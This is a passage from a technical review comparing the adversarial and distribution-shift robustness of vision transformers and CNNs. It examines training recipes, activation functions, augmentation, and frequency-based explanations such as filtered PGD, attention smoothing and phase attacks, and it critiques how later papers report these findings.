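The gap had been much larger between public checkpoints. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, accuracy under the same attack at the same radius was 30.2% for the public DeiT-S and 13.2% for a ResNet-50 variant. The lead shrank from 17 points to about four, mostly because DeiT-S did eight points worse under the shortened recipe. Sampling error on the 1,000 images Shao and colleagues used is about 1.5 points, too small to explain the difference. Longer training and extra regularization probably gave the public DeiT-S part of its lead.

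### Adversarial training and the activation function

A useful comparison at 4/255 needs adversarially trained models. Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on one-step PGD examples at that radius. ResNet-50 trained without trouble, but DeiT-S collapsed, with a robust accuracy of only about 4% under five-step PGD. They blamed excessive regularization, arguing that heavy augmentation and adversarial perturbations together made the training images too difficult for DeiT-S to learn from.

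To fix this, they gradually increased the strength of the augmentation over the first ten epochs, for example by raising the distortion level in RandAugment from 1 to 9. DeiT-S then reached about 44% accuracy under the same attack.

ResNet-50 was now clearly behind DeiT-S. Bai and colleagues then replaced ResNet-50's ReLU activations with GELU, which DeiT-S uses, and retrained it. The table gives accuracy in percent, with all attacks limited to perturbations of 4/255.

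| Model | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 38.70 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 44.01 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 43.95 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

Switching to GELU raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.1 points, which eliminated its deficit against the transformer. The remaining difference of 0.01 points is five images in 50,000, and a second training run would probably change either model's accuracy by more than that. Testing only with five-step PGD would have understated the effect, because the gain under that attack was only 5.3 points.

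The two functions look almost the same when plotted:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x), and GELU(x) = x · Φ(x),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They differ in their slopes near zero. Between x = −0.01 and x = 0.01, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while that of GELU goes from 0.49 to 0.51. This matters in adversarial training because a gradient computed at one image is a good guide to the loss a few gray levels away only if the slopes inside the network don't jump in between. Bai and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on smooth activations, which had found that ReLU weakens adversarial training for this reason. Their training attack took a single step, so it probably depended on smooth gradients even more than a longer attack would.

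### How closely the recipes matched

According to the paper's abstract, CNNs "can easily be as robust as Transformers" if they properly adopt the transformers' training recipes. In adversarial training, however, only the activation function transferred successfully to ResNet-50. Its training collapsed with AdamW, and became very unstable and sometimes collapsed with RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix. The final comparison is therefore between a ResNet-50 trained with SGD and light augmentation and a DeiT-S trained with AdamW and heavy augmentation.

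Bai and colleagues also did the reverse, training DeiT-S with the CNN recipe. Training was stable, but clean accuracy fell to 59.9%, and robust accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%. They attributed the drops to overfitting, which occurs in transformers without heavy augmentation, and to SGD, which, unlike AdamW, works poorly with attention layers because their gradients differ greatly in size.

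Put together, these results show how much a common recipe can favour one side (robust accuracy in percent under 100-step PGD):

| Recipe | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| CNN recipe: SGD, stepwise learning rate, light augmentation | 40.27 with GELU, 32.26 with ReLU | 31.9 |
| Transformer recipe: AdamW, smooth learning rate, heavy augmentation with warm-up | Collapsed with AdamW | 40.32 |

ResNet-50 leads the transformer by eight points when both networks use the CNN recipe and GELU. There is no working ResNet-50 to compare under the transformer recipe. The two networks are equal only when both use GELU and each has a recipe that works for it.

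The comparison by Bai and colleagues is enough to refute a strong claim that transformers are more robust. An adversarially trained CNN of about the same size and clean accuracy was as robust as DeiT-S to ℓ∞ attacks, though later researchers also tested the same models under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The comparison is weaker evidence about attention itself, because attention may have given DeiT-S an advantage that the rest of its recipe cancelled, or a disadvantage that the recipe offset. The two models also received different amounts of tuning. Bai and colleagues designed the augmentation warm-up for DeiT-S, and they report no ResNet-50 trained with it, nor one that combines GELU with AdamW.

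A complete match was possible for normal training, where a ResNet-50 trained with AdamW, the smooth learning rate schedule and all three augmentations had a clean accuracy of 76.3%. Bai and colleagues tested this model on unusual images but did not report its accuracy under AutoAttack. Their figures of 22.1% and 17.8% for undefended models therefore still come from models trained with different optimizers and augmentation.

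### Texture patches and CutMix

The experiment with the closest match used a different kind of attack, the Texture Patch Attack, which covers part of the image with patches from a dictionary of textures and optimizes their patterns to fool the model. Bai and colleagues allowed four patches covering at most 10% of the image and counted any wrong label as a success. They tested undefended models because these already withstood a fair share of the attacks.

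DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, a gap of 28 points between two models with equal clean accuracy. One might credit attention, which can draw on the rest of the image when something hides a part of it. Bai and colleagues suspected CutMix, which trains the network on partly covered objects. They retrained ResNet-50 with every combination of the three augmentations:

| Augmentation of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under texture patches |
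|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| RandAugment | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| MixUp | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| RandAugment and MixUp | 75.7 | 31.7 |
| RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| MixUp and CutMix | 77.1 | 39.8 |
| All three | 76.4 | 48.6 |

CutMix alone raised ResNet-50 above DeiT-S. The best combination, CutMix with RandAugment, reached 52.4% and was still 5.6 points ahead of DeiT-S when the attack used ten patches. The last row is the most direct comparison because DeiT-S also trained with all three augmentations. In that row, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S differ by less than one point (48.6% against 47.7%). The optimizers still differed, but augmentation accounts for almost all of the original gap for this attack.

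Adding MixUp to CutMix lowered accuracy under attack from 49.1% to 39.8%, so a researcher who had tried only the two together would have concluded that the transformer was more robust.

### RobustART and its aligned settings

A larger study from the same year, *Robust ART*, reached the opposite conclusion on adversarial robustness. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 architectures from 15 families under what they call aligned settings. They trained every model for 100 epochs with the same type of learning rate schedule, the same batch size and only light augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes). They then ran nine attacks, each at three strengths (radii of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks). Under these conditions, they ranked undefended transformers first for adversarial robustness, MLP-Mixers second and CNNs last.

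These settings also did not use the same optimizer for every network. Tang and colleagues trained the CNNs with SGD, but used AdamW for the transformers and Mixers because SGD fails on them. They also tested AdamW on several CNNs, and its effect depended on the network. It usually made ResNet-50 less robust, but it raised the small MobileNetV3's robustness under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%.

Light augmentation handicapped the transformers. ViT-B/16 reached a clean accuracy of only 66.7%, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50. This matters for the ranking because Tang and colleagues measure robustness only over images that a model classifies correctly before the attack:

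R = (images correct before and after the attack) / (images correct before the attack).

A model that misclassifies many clean images can score well on this measure, since the images it gets right may be the easy ones. Multiplying R by the clean accuracy gives the share of all images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, which is the usual definition of robust accuracy. The table gives this product for the smallest radius, counting an image only if every attack fails on it.

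| Undefended model | Clean accuracy | Survivors among correct images | Survivors among all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, light augmentation | 66.7 | 22.3 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16, DeiT's recipe | 75.1 | 18.7 | 14.0 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16, light augmentation | 62.6 | 19.9 | 12.4 |

DeiT's training recipe appears to lower ViT-B/16's robustness by almost four points on the paper's own measure. The drop is less than one point when measured over all images.

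The transformers' lead remains after the conversion. Tang and colleagues report 9.6% for a large CNN, WideResNet-101-2, and its share among all images can only be lower. But MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, came close to ViT-B/16, while Swin, which has attention, behaved more like a CNN. The same grouping appeared in transfer attacks, where ViTs, DeiTs and Mixers resisted adversarial examples made on CNNs better than those made on one another. Attention is therefore a doubtful explanation for the ranking. ViTs and Mixers share other features, such as disjoint patches, a single resolution throughout and, in this study, the AdamW optimizer.

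The lead also depends on the radius and the attack, as it did in the first measurements. ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 0.06% of its originally correct images at the middle strength and none at the largest. Under PGD, DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt, a ResNet with grouped filters, at 0.5/255 and less robust at 2/255. ViT did better than ResNet under AutoAttack and worse under FGSM.

The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Tang and colleagues ranked transformers ahead among undefended models at a perturbation of half a gray level, and Bai and colleagues also found the undefended transformer slightly ahead at a quarter of a gray level. Bai and colleagues found parity only between adversarially trained models, at four gray levels (4/255).

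Tang and colleagues confirmed one of the main findings on adversarial training. Their ViT-B/16 did not converge when they combined standard PGD training with DeiT's heavy augmentation. With light augmentation it did converge, and its clean accuracy fell from 66.6% to 60.1%, while ResNet-50's fell from 76.3% to 57.8%.

In a second method, Tang and colleagues trained the network on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images. ViT-B/16's clean accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.0%, while that of the CNNs fell. Based on such results, they recommend adversarial training for transformers in general. However, when they used DeiT's recipe with perturbations of 0.5/255, clean accuracy fell slightly, from 75.1% to 74.7%. The earlier gain may have occurred because the perturbed images substituted for the augmentation that the ViT lacked.

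### What a fair comparison would hold equal

The adversarial training results support the objection by Shao and colleagues that a shared recipe can favour one architecture. The CNN recipe lowers DeiT-S's score by eight points, and the transformer recipe severely degrades ResNet-50's performance. RobustART also supports the objection, since its shared augmentation left ViT-B/16 almost ten points behind ResNet-50 on clean images.

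Their alternative, comparing checkpoints that each model's designers tuned, is harder to accept because such checkpoints differ in many ways. The most similar pair that Shao and colleagues tested is probably Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S. Both have about 50 million parameters and reduce resolution in stages, and ConvNeXt's designers closely followed the training methods of transformers. Under AutoAttack at 0.001, the undefended convolutional network, ConvNeXt-S, was more robust than Swin-S, keeping 15.9% accuracy against 7.9%. Both were well below the public DeiT-S, at 30.2%. One pair can't settle the matter, but this result counts against the view that attention made the public transformers robust.

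A comparison cannot match training recipe, accuracy and model size all at once. When Bai and colleagues repeated their tests on unusual images with DeiT's full 300-epoch recipe, ResNet-50 reached a clean accuracy of 78.1% and DeiT-S 79.9%. They considered this comparison unfair to ResNet-50, so they compared DeiT-S with ResNet-101 instead, which has similar accuracy (80.2%) but twice as many parameters as DeiT-S.

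Two models can be the same size by parameter count but differ in how much computation they need. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, point out that ViT-L with 32-pixel patches and ViT-L with 16-pixel patches both have about 305 million parameters, but the second needs four times as much computation per image. They also object that Bai and colleagues weakened DeiT by cutting its epochs and regularizers, which they think makes the comparison of limited use to someone who wants the most robust model available.

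That complaint is fair from a practitioner's point of view. A better way to find out what attention contributes would be to search the same range of optimizers, schedules, augmentations and activations for both architectures, with the same computing budget, and compare the best results. Bai and colleagues came closest to this when they compared augmentations under texture patch attacks, but they did so only for ResNet-50.

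### Robustness to images that no attacker has changed

Many papers also use "robustness" to mean accuracy on images that differ from the training data for reasons other than an attack. Results on such images often appear as evidence in the debate about adversarial robustness, and they are mixed.

Bai and colleagues found that transformers did clearly better than convolutional networks on ImageNet-C (images with noise, blur and other corruptions), Stylized-ImageNet (images with altered textures) and ImageNet-A (difficult photographs). On ImageNet-A, DeiT-S had an accuracy of 12.2%, while ResNet-50 had 3.2% with its classic training recipe and 6.3% with the best recipe they found. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S reached only 5.2%. They concluded that the advantage comes from self-attention.

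ImageNet-A is a poor choice for comparing DeiT-S with ResNet-50. Its photographs contain no computed perturbation, although they are often called "natural adversarial examples". As Tang and colleagues explain, the dataset's creators collected photographs and deleted those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. This selection therefore accounts for part of ResNet-50's low score. DeiT-S also beat the best ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, which do not have this problem, but by smaller margins.

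Tang and colleagues instead found that CNNs did better than vision transformers on corrupted images. Data augmentation seems to explain the difference. On their ImageNet-C scale, where higher is better, ViT-B/16 scored 30.0 with light augmentation and ResNet-50 scored 41.4. With DeiT's training recipe, ViT-B/16 rose to 41.5.

Pinto and colleagues tested the role of attention by comparing ViT and Swin with stronger CNNs, ConvNeXt and BiT. They kept the standard training recipes and used checkpoints with the same pretraining data. They measured how much the models relied on misleading features, how accurate they were on shifted datasets, how reliable their confidence estimates were, and how well they detected unfamiliar images. None of these tests used optimized adversarial perturbations.

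In an experiment on misleading features, Pinto and colleagues trained the models on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, either of which was enough to determine the label. They then replaced the photograph or the digit with a random one. With a random photograph, accuracy stayed above 99% for every model except ViT-L, which had 95.7%. With a random digit, accuracy fell to roughly 50%, the level of guessing, for all models. Both transformers and CNNs had learned the digit, which was simpler, and ignored the photograph, even though attention lets a transformer compare both halves from the first layer.

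No architecture was consistently best on the other tests. On ImageNet-A, ConvNeXt-B had an accuracy of 52.6%, Swin-B 49.7% and ViT-B 24.2%. Among the large versions, Swin-L scored 59.5% and ConvNeXt-L 58.2%. ViT-L relied least on texture, and ConvNeXt relied least on backgrounds. These results undermine Bai and colleagues' conclusion that self-attention explains the transformers' advantage on unusual images, because ConvNeXt, which has no attention, did about as well. They do not show how ConvNeXt and ViT compare under PGD or AutoAttack.

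### How later papers report these results

The claim from early 2021 that transformers resist adversarial attacks better than CNNs still appears in papers. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) repeated it in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, citing Shao and colleagues. Vlachogiannis and Koutsomitropoulos (2025) repeat it in *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* and attribute the advantage to self-attention. They even cite Bai and colleagues in support, although they add that the advantage shrinks when CNNs use similar training techniques.

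Other papers overstate how well Bai and colleagues matched their models. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes their study as unifying all optimizers and augmentation schedules, and reports that CNNs became as robust as transformers after adopting AdamW and strong augmentation. But in adversarial training, those two changes made ResNet-50 unstable or caused it to collapse. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) correctly reports the main finding, that transformers are not inherently more robust, but attributes it to "unified training settings". A 2026 review, *In Transformer We Trust?*, traces the early claims to unfair comparisons between large, heavily pretrained transformers and smaller CNNs. It concludes that transformers are as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as CNNs but fail in different ways, which it links partly to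 the spatial frequencies each kind of model relies on.

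## Frequency explanations, 2021 to 2026

The most common explanation for why undefended transformers are more robust than CNNs at small perturbation radii is that CNNs depend on fine detail, such as fur and sharp edges, while transformers depend on coarse shapes. Small adversarial perturbations consist mostly of fine detail, so they would harm CNNs more.

### Coarse and fine patterns in an image

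Spatial frequency is the number of times brightness rises and falls across an image. A sky that darkens gradually has a low frequency, and fur has a high one. A row of pixels with the values 100, 104, 100, 104 is the sum of a constant 102 and an alternation between −2 and +2. The constant has frequency zero, and the alternation has the highest frequency a row of pixels can represent.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) makes the same split for a whole image. It writes each colour channel of a 224×224 image as a weighted sum of 50,176 fixed cosine patterns, from a uniform gray to a fine checkerboard. The Fourier transform uses waves that can also shift sideways. For an image x of M×N pixels, the coefficient at frequency (u, v) is

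F(u, v) = Σ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N)),

where the sum runs over all pixels (m, n). This complex number has a magnitude, which gives the strength of the wave, and a phase, which gives the position of its crests. Both transforms are reversible, so one can change some frequencies and convert the result back to pixels.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, give a reason why fine detail should be fragile. Most of the energy in natural photographs is at low frequencies and falls off steeply towards high ones, whereas random pixel noise has equal energy at every frequency. They measured the ratio

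SNR(r) = (energy of the image at frequency r) / (energy of the perturbation at frequency r)

for several kinds of noise and for attacks including FGSM and PGD, and it fell steeply as the frequency rose. A perturbation therefore drowns out fine detail first. This part of the hypothesis concerns images and attacks, and it holds whichever network the attacker targets. The disputed part is whether CNNs and transformers differ in how much they use the fragile detail, and whether that difference explains their robustness.

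### Filtering the perturbation

Shao and colleagues tested the idea with a filtered PGD attack. They ran ordinary 40-step PGD, took the DCT of the resulting perturbation, deleted some of the coefficients and converted the rest back to pixels:

x_filtered = x + IDCT( DCT(x_PGD − x) ⊙ M ).

IDCT is the inverse transform, and the mask M has ones for the coefficients to keep and zeros elsewhere. The low-pass mask keeps the 32×32 lowest frequencies, about 2% of all coefficients. The high-pass mask keeps the 192×192 highest, about 73%. Neither mask keeps the remaining quarter, which represents patterns coarse in one direction and fine in the other.

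The table gives accuracy in percent at a radius of 0.003 (about 0.77/255) for undefended models.

| Model | Clean | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 68.1 | 60.7 | 24.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 64.3 | 53.1 | 14.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 64.1 | 62.3 | 23.4 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 64.7 | 32.5 | 10.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 79.0 | 24.4 | 8.1 |
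| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 66.3 | 17.1 | 3.2 |
| ResNet50-swsl | 81.2 | 74.9 | 12.4 | 2.9 |

The high frequencies alone reduced ResNet50-32x4d's accuracy to 17.1% but left ViT-B's at 53.1%. At a radius of 0.01, their accuracies were 3.3% and 33.4%. The low frequencies harmed these two models about equally and hardly affected ConvNeXt. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, came between the ResNets and the ViTs. Hybrids that put convolutions in front of a ViT also lost much more accuracy to the high frequencies than plain ViTs.

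The filtered results for ConvNeXt and MLP-Mixer may come from a stronger attack than the one used on the other models. In the paper's frequency results, these two models' accuracy under the whole perturbation matches their AutoAttack results, not their PGD results. The last column above uses the paper's main PGD results instead.

A more serious problem is that the filter comes after the attack. PGD searched for a harmful perturbation of any frequency, and the filter then removed part of it, so what remained may not be the most harmful high-frequency or low-frequency perturbation. PGD also made a separate perturbation for each model. If it puts less energy into high frequencies when it attacks a ViT, the ViT will do well in the high-frequency column even if it is just as sensitive to fine detail as a convolutional network. The low-pass mask is also so narrow that a perturbation with its energy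 spread evenly over all frequencies would keep only 2% of that energy.

Filtering greatly weakened the attack at a radius of 0.1 (about 25/255). ViT-S had 0.0% accuracy under the whole perturbation, 56.2% under the low frequencies alone, and 23.4% under the high frequencies alone. An attack optimized within either band would almost certainly do far more damage at such a large radius. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which part of an ordinary PGD perturbation does the damage, but much weaker evidence about which frequencies each network is vulnerable to.

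Shao and colleagues also visualized the features in the first block of each network. The ResNet features contained obvious lines and edges, which were hard to find in the ViT-B features. However, to get feature maps of equal size, they enlarged the images for the ViTs to 1,792 pixels on a side and kept the images for the CNNs at 224. This eightfold enlargement spreads each edge over about eight times as many pixels and leaves less fine detail in each patch, which may partly explain why the ViT features looked smoother.

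### Filtering the image

Benz and colleagues filtered clean images by frequency and measured the models' accuracy on them. As they removed more of the high frequencies, the CNNs' accuracy fell more sharply than the ViTs'. A ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images was more accurate than ViT-L when the filter let most frequencies through, but less accurate when it let through only the lowest. When they removed low frequencies instead, the ViTs' accuracy fell most steeply.

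Other groups found the same difference on ImageNet. According to *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), CNNs depend more on high-frequency texture than ViTs do. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) reports that ViT-B outperforms a ResNet on the low-frequency content of images, and that Swin and two other modified transformers are more accurate than ViT-B on high-frequency content. This variation among transformers is consistent with the early AutoAttack results, in which Swin was much less robust than the plain ViTs.

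These experiments establish fairly well that public CNNs and plain ViTs use different frequencies. They include no attacks, so the link to robustness is a correlation between two properties of the same models. The correlation also has an exception in the study by Benz and colleagues. MLP-Mixer responded to filtering much as a CNN does, but under PGD at 0.3/255, Mixer-B kept 36.6% accuracy, about five points more than the ViT-B trained on the same data and far more than ResNet-50. If reliance on fine detail determined robustness, Mixer-B should have been about as easy to fool as a CNN.

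The same paper offers a rival explanation based on shift invariance, a CNN's ability to recognize a pattern wherever it appears. Benz and colleagues trained three small networks to tell apart just two images, one with a vertical black stripe in the centre and one with a horizontal stripe. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation needed an ℓ2 norm of 12.55 for the CNN, 25.06 for a fully connected network and 27.82 for the ViT. The perturbation for the CNN had stripes all over the image, while the one for the fully connected network had a single stripe in the centre, the only place where that network had learned to detect one. Shift invariance may therefore let an attacker add the same misleading pattern in many places. Two images are too few to establish this, and Benz and colleagues call the link vague.

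### Why attention smooths differences between tokens

In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) proposed a mechanism in which attention acts as a low-pass filter, which damps high frequencies, and convolution acts as a high-pass filter, which amplifies them.

Attention averages tokens with positive weights, which shrinks the differences between them. Suppose one component of the token vectors alternates between 100 and 104 across the image, and attention gives each token a weight of 0.6 and its neighbour a weight of 0.4. The high value becomes 0.6 × 104 + 0.4 × 100 = 102.4 and the low one becomes 101.6. The average is still 102, but the variation around it falls from ±2 to ±0.4. A convolution can also have negative weights, which can enlarge the differences. With a weight of 2 for each position and −1 for its neighbour, the values become 108 and 96, and the variation grows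 to ±6.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved a general version. Let A be any matrix that softmax produces and z one entry of all the tokens. Split z into its average over the tokens, DC(z), and everything else, HC(z). Then

‖HC(Aᵗz)‖ / ‖DC(Aᵗz)‖ → 0 as t → ∞.

This follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem. All entries of A are positive and its rows sum to one, so A leaves a constant signal unchanged, and applying A repeatedly shrinks every other component.

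The theorem is about endless repetition of attention alone, and a real transformer has twelve or so layers with other parts between them. Wang and colleagues also bound what one attention layer can do to the non-constant part. It can grow by at most a factor of

√( n·e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + n − 1) ) · ‖W_V‖,

where n is the number of tokens, α the largest absolute score before softmax, and W_V the matrix that computes the values. For 196 tokens, α = 2 and a W_V of norm 1, the factor is about 6.5, so the bound does not guarantee any damping in a single layer. The shortcut around each attention step also carries the unsmoothed tokens forward. Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts and fully connected layers slow the smoothing down but cannot favour high frequencies over low ones.

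Park and Kim acknowledge that such a proof does not settle how whole attention blocks behave, and they measured that behavior by taking the Fourier transform of the features before and after each part of trained networks. In a ViT, attention almost always reduced high frequencies, except in the early layers, where it amplified them as convolution does. The fully connected layers increased them. Over the whole network, the ViT tended to reduce high frequencies and the ResNet to amplify them. Attention in Swin also reduced high frequencies.

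However, the frequencies that attention damps are low ones in the image. A ViT with 16-pixel patches has a 14×14 grid of tokens, so the fastest alternation between tokens has seven cycles across the image. The low-pass mask in the filtered PGD experiment keeps patterns of up to about 15 cycles, so even that alternation counts as low-frequency there. Finer patterns lie mostly inside single patches, where the network's first matrix converts them into token entries before attention acts. Smoothing between tokens could still weaken the effect of fine perturbations later on, but the theorem does not imply that it does.

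Park and Kim also tested robustness, using random noise confined to a narrow band of frequencies. High-frequency noise lowered the ResNet's accuracy more than the ViT's, while low-frequency noise did the opposite. This experiment is better than filtered PGD in one respect, because it used the same kind of noise on both networks. Park and Kim had also trained both from scratch with the same DeiT-style recipe, so different training is a less likely cause of the result. But random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, as the early experiments on handwritten digits showed.

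### Attacks on magnitude and phase

If transformers depend on coarse patterns, an attack that can easily change coarse patterns should hurt them more. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built such an attack. They wrote the Fourier transform of an image X as M·e^(iφ), with magnitude M and phase φ, and formed the attacked image as

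X′ = F⁻¹( M · δ_mag · e^(i(φ + δ_phase)) ) + δ_pixel.

A magnitude attack changes only δ_mag, a phase attack only δ_phase and a pixel attack only δ_pixel. Each minimizes

λ · L₂(X′, X) − CE(f(X′), y)

over up to 1,000 steps. The first term keeps the image close to the original, and the second increases the cross-entropy loss of the classifier f for the correct label y. A smaller λ gives a stronger attack.

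To compare different kinds of attack, Kim and colleagues measured the size of each change by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where higher values mean smaller changes. The typical change to a pixel value is about 8 gray levels at 30 dB, 2.5 at 40 dB and 0.8 at 50 dB.

The ranking depended on the size of the change even for standard attacks. Under FGSM, DeiT-S was more robust than both ResNets above 40 dB but about equal to them between 30 and 35 dB. Under PGD, all models failed on almost every image when the change was large and differed only above about 40 dB. In the new attacks, the ranking depended on the kind of change as well:

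| Size of change | Pixel attack | Magnitude and phase attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, with high success rates | Transformers equal to ResNets or more robust | Transformers less robust than ResNets |
| Smaller, above 45 to 50 dB | Transformers more robust | ViTs and DeiT-S about equal to ResNets |

The transformers in the main comparison had more pretraining data than the ResNets, but the trends were similar among models trained on ImageNet alone. The ViT-B with extra pretraining data was more robust than the one without it at perturbation strengths below 45 dB, and less robust at higher strengths.

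Kim and colleagues then restricted the phase attack to one band of frequencies. Unlike the filter of Shao and colleagues, this restriction applied while the attack was being optimized. Changing only the high band was the least effective option against ViT-B, but against ResNet-50 it was more effective than changing all frequencies. This is the most direct evidence for a difference in vulnerability, because the experimenters chose the band and the attack optimized within it.

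It also shows a weakness in the attack. Anything an attacker can do in the high band alone is also possible when all frequencies are available, so the unrestricted attack on ResNet-50 must have missed better solutions. The same reasoning applies to the main result. A pixel attack can set each pixel freely, so it can produce any image that a phase attack can. A perfect pixel attack would therefore do at least as well as a phase attack at the same PSNR. But the phase attack was stronger on the ViTs and Swin, so the pixel attack overstated their robustness.

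One of the paper's measurements may explain why. Kim and colleagues moved in a straight line from the original image to the attacked one and tracked the direction in which the features of ViT-B and Swin-B changed. This direction turned sharply at some points on the way to the pixel-attacked image but hardly turned on the way to the phase-attacked image. Gradients are poor guides for an attack where the features change direction so abruptly, so some of the transformers' lead under pixel attacks may reflect weaker attacks rather than greater robustness. These attacks were not AutoAttack, which includes a search without gradients, so the finding does not carry over directly to the early AutoAttack results.

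Two further experiments concern how much the networks use phase. When Kim and colleagues combined the magnitude of one image with the phase of another, ViT-B predicted the phase image's label in 33.92% of cases and ResNet-50 in 2.04%. Both predicted the magnitude image's label in less than 0.3% of cases. ViT-B evidently needs the right phase much more than the right magnitude. In the second experiment, ViT-B kept 85.6% accuracy when all magnitudes were reduced by 90%. This result is less informative, because scaling every magnitude by the same factor only darkens the image.

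The 2026 review *In Transformer We Trust?* states that CNNs remain relatively stable under phase perturbations while ViTs suffer large drops. In the original experiments, however, a strong enough phase attack fooled every model on nearly every image, and the ViTs were no more vulnerable than the CNNs when the change was small. The review also credits frequency-aware adversarial training for the 59.8% robust accuracy that Shao and colleagues measured, but that figure came from an undefended ViT trained with SAM.

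*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) extends the work on phase to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Its attack is a version of PGD that projects the perturbation into a chosen frequency band at every step. On 400 samples at a radius of 8/255, the attack was highly effective whether it used low frequencies, high frequencies or all of them. The paper concludes that no single band is responsible and attributes many failures to phase shifts, which occur even when an image is moved sideways. The attack avoids the main flaw of filtered PGD. But 8/255 is so large that undefended models usually fail against any competent attack, so success in every band at that radius does not rule out one band being more effective at smaller radii.

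### Spectral importance scores

Luo and colleagues developed a way to measure how much a classifier uses each frequency band. They divide the spectrum into bands, make a copy of each image for every possible combination of bands, keeping only those bands, and feed the copies to the classifier. With four bands there are 16 combinations. The value v of a combination is the average gain in the log-probability of the correct label compared with the copy that has no bands.

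A band's importance is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. For band i out of K bands, it is

ψᵢ = Σ (1/K) · C(K−1, |S|)⁻¹ · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all combinations S that lack band i, and C(K−1, |S|) counts the combinations of the same size. Suppose there are only two bands, and the low one alone is worth 2.0, the high one alone 0.5 and both together 3.0. The low band adds 2.0 when it comes first and 2.5 when it comes second, so its importance is 2.25. That of the high band is 0.75, and the two add up to the total. Luo and colleagues condense the importance of all the bands into a robustness score between 0 and 1.

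They applied the method to many public CNNs and to transformers including ViT and Swin. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports that the scores correlate with the models' average errors under adversarial attacks and under corruptions. The scores improve on a single filter because they account for how frequency bands work together. But the models differ in training as well as architecture, so the correlation cannot separate the effects of the two any better than the first comparisons of public checkpoints could.

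Luo and colleagues also trained three copies of ResNet-18 on small photographs, one on normal images, one on images where only the low frequencies were informative, and one on images where only the high frequencies were. They replaced the other frequencies with those of random training images. Both restricted networks fitted their training data well. The high-frequency one generalized poorly to new images, while the low-frequency one generalized better and withstood random noise better. The architecture was the same, so the choice of frequencies caused the difference. The experiment shows that training alone can change which frequencies a CNN uses, but it tested random noise, not attacks.

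### Networks after adversarial training

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, examined what happens to a CNN's frequencies after adversarial training. They started with undefended models on CIFAR-10 and two other sets of small images, attacked them at 8/255 and removed high frequencies from the attacked images. With only the lowest frequencies left, CNNs did about equally well on attacked and clean images, while ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-B already did 10 to 20 points worse on attacked ones. The low-frequency parts of the perturbation thus did more of the damage in transformers than in CNNs, in line with Kim and colleagues' results.

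They then combined the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of the clean one, and vice versa. The middle and high frequencies of the perturbation caused most of the damage to an undefended ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of the damage to an adversarially trained one. Perturbations made against the adversarially trained network also had less high-frequency energy. Adversarial training had therefore given a CNN the pattern considered typical of transformers under the hypothesis, with no change to its architecture.

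Training on one kind of image change does not protect against changes at every frequency. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B on blurred or noisy images, which are ordinary corruptions and not adversarial attacks, despite the title. Training on strong blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but made almost no difference on noisy ones, and training on noise did not help with blur.

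If CNNs are weaker because they rely on fine detail, and adversarial training removes that reliance, the two families should end up about equally robust. Bai and colleagues got nearly identical AutoAttack results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which fits this prediction. But the ResNet caught up only after they replaced ReLU with GELU, and the frequency hypothesis does not explain why the activation function should matter so much.

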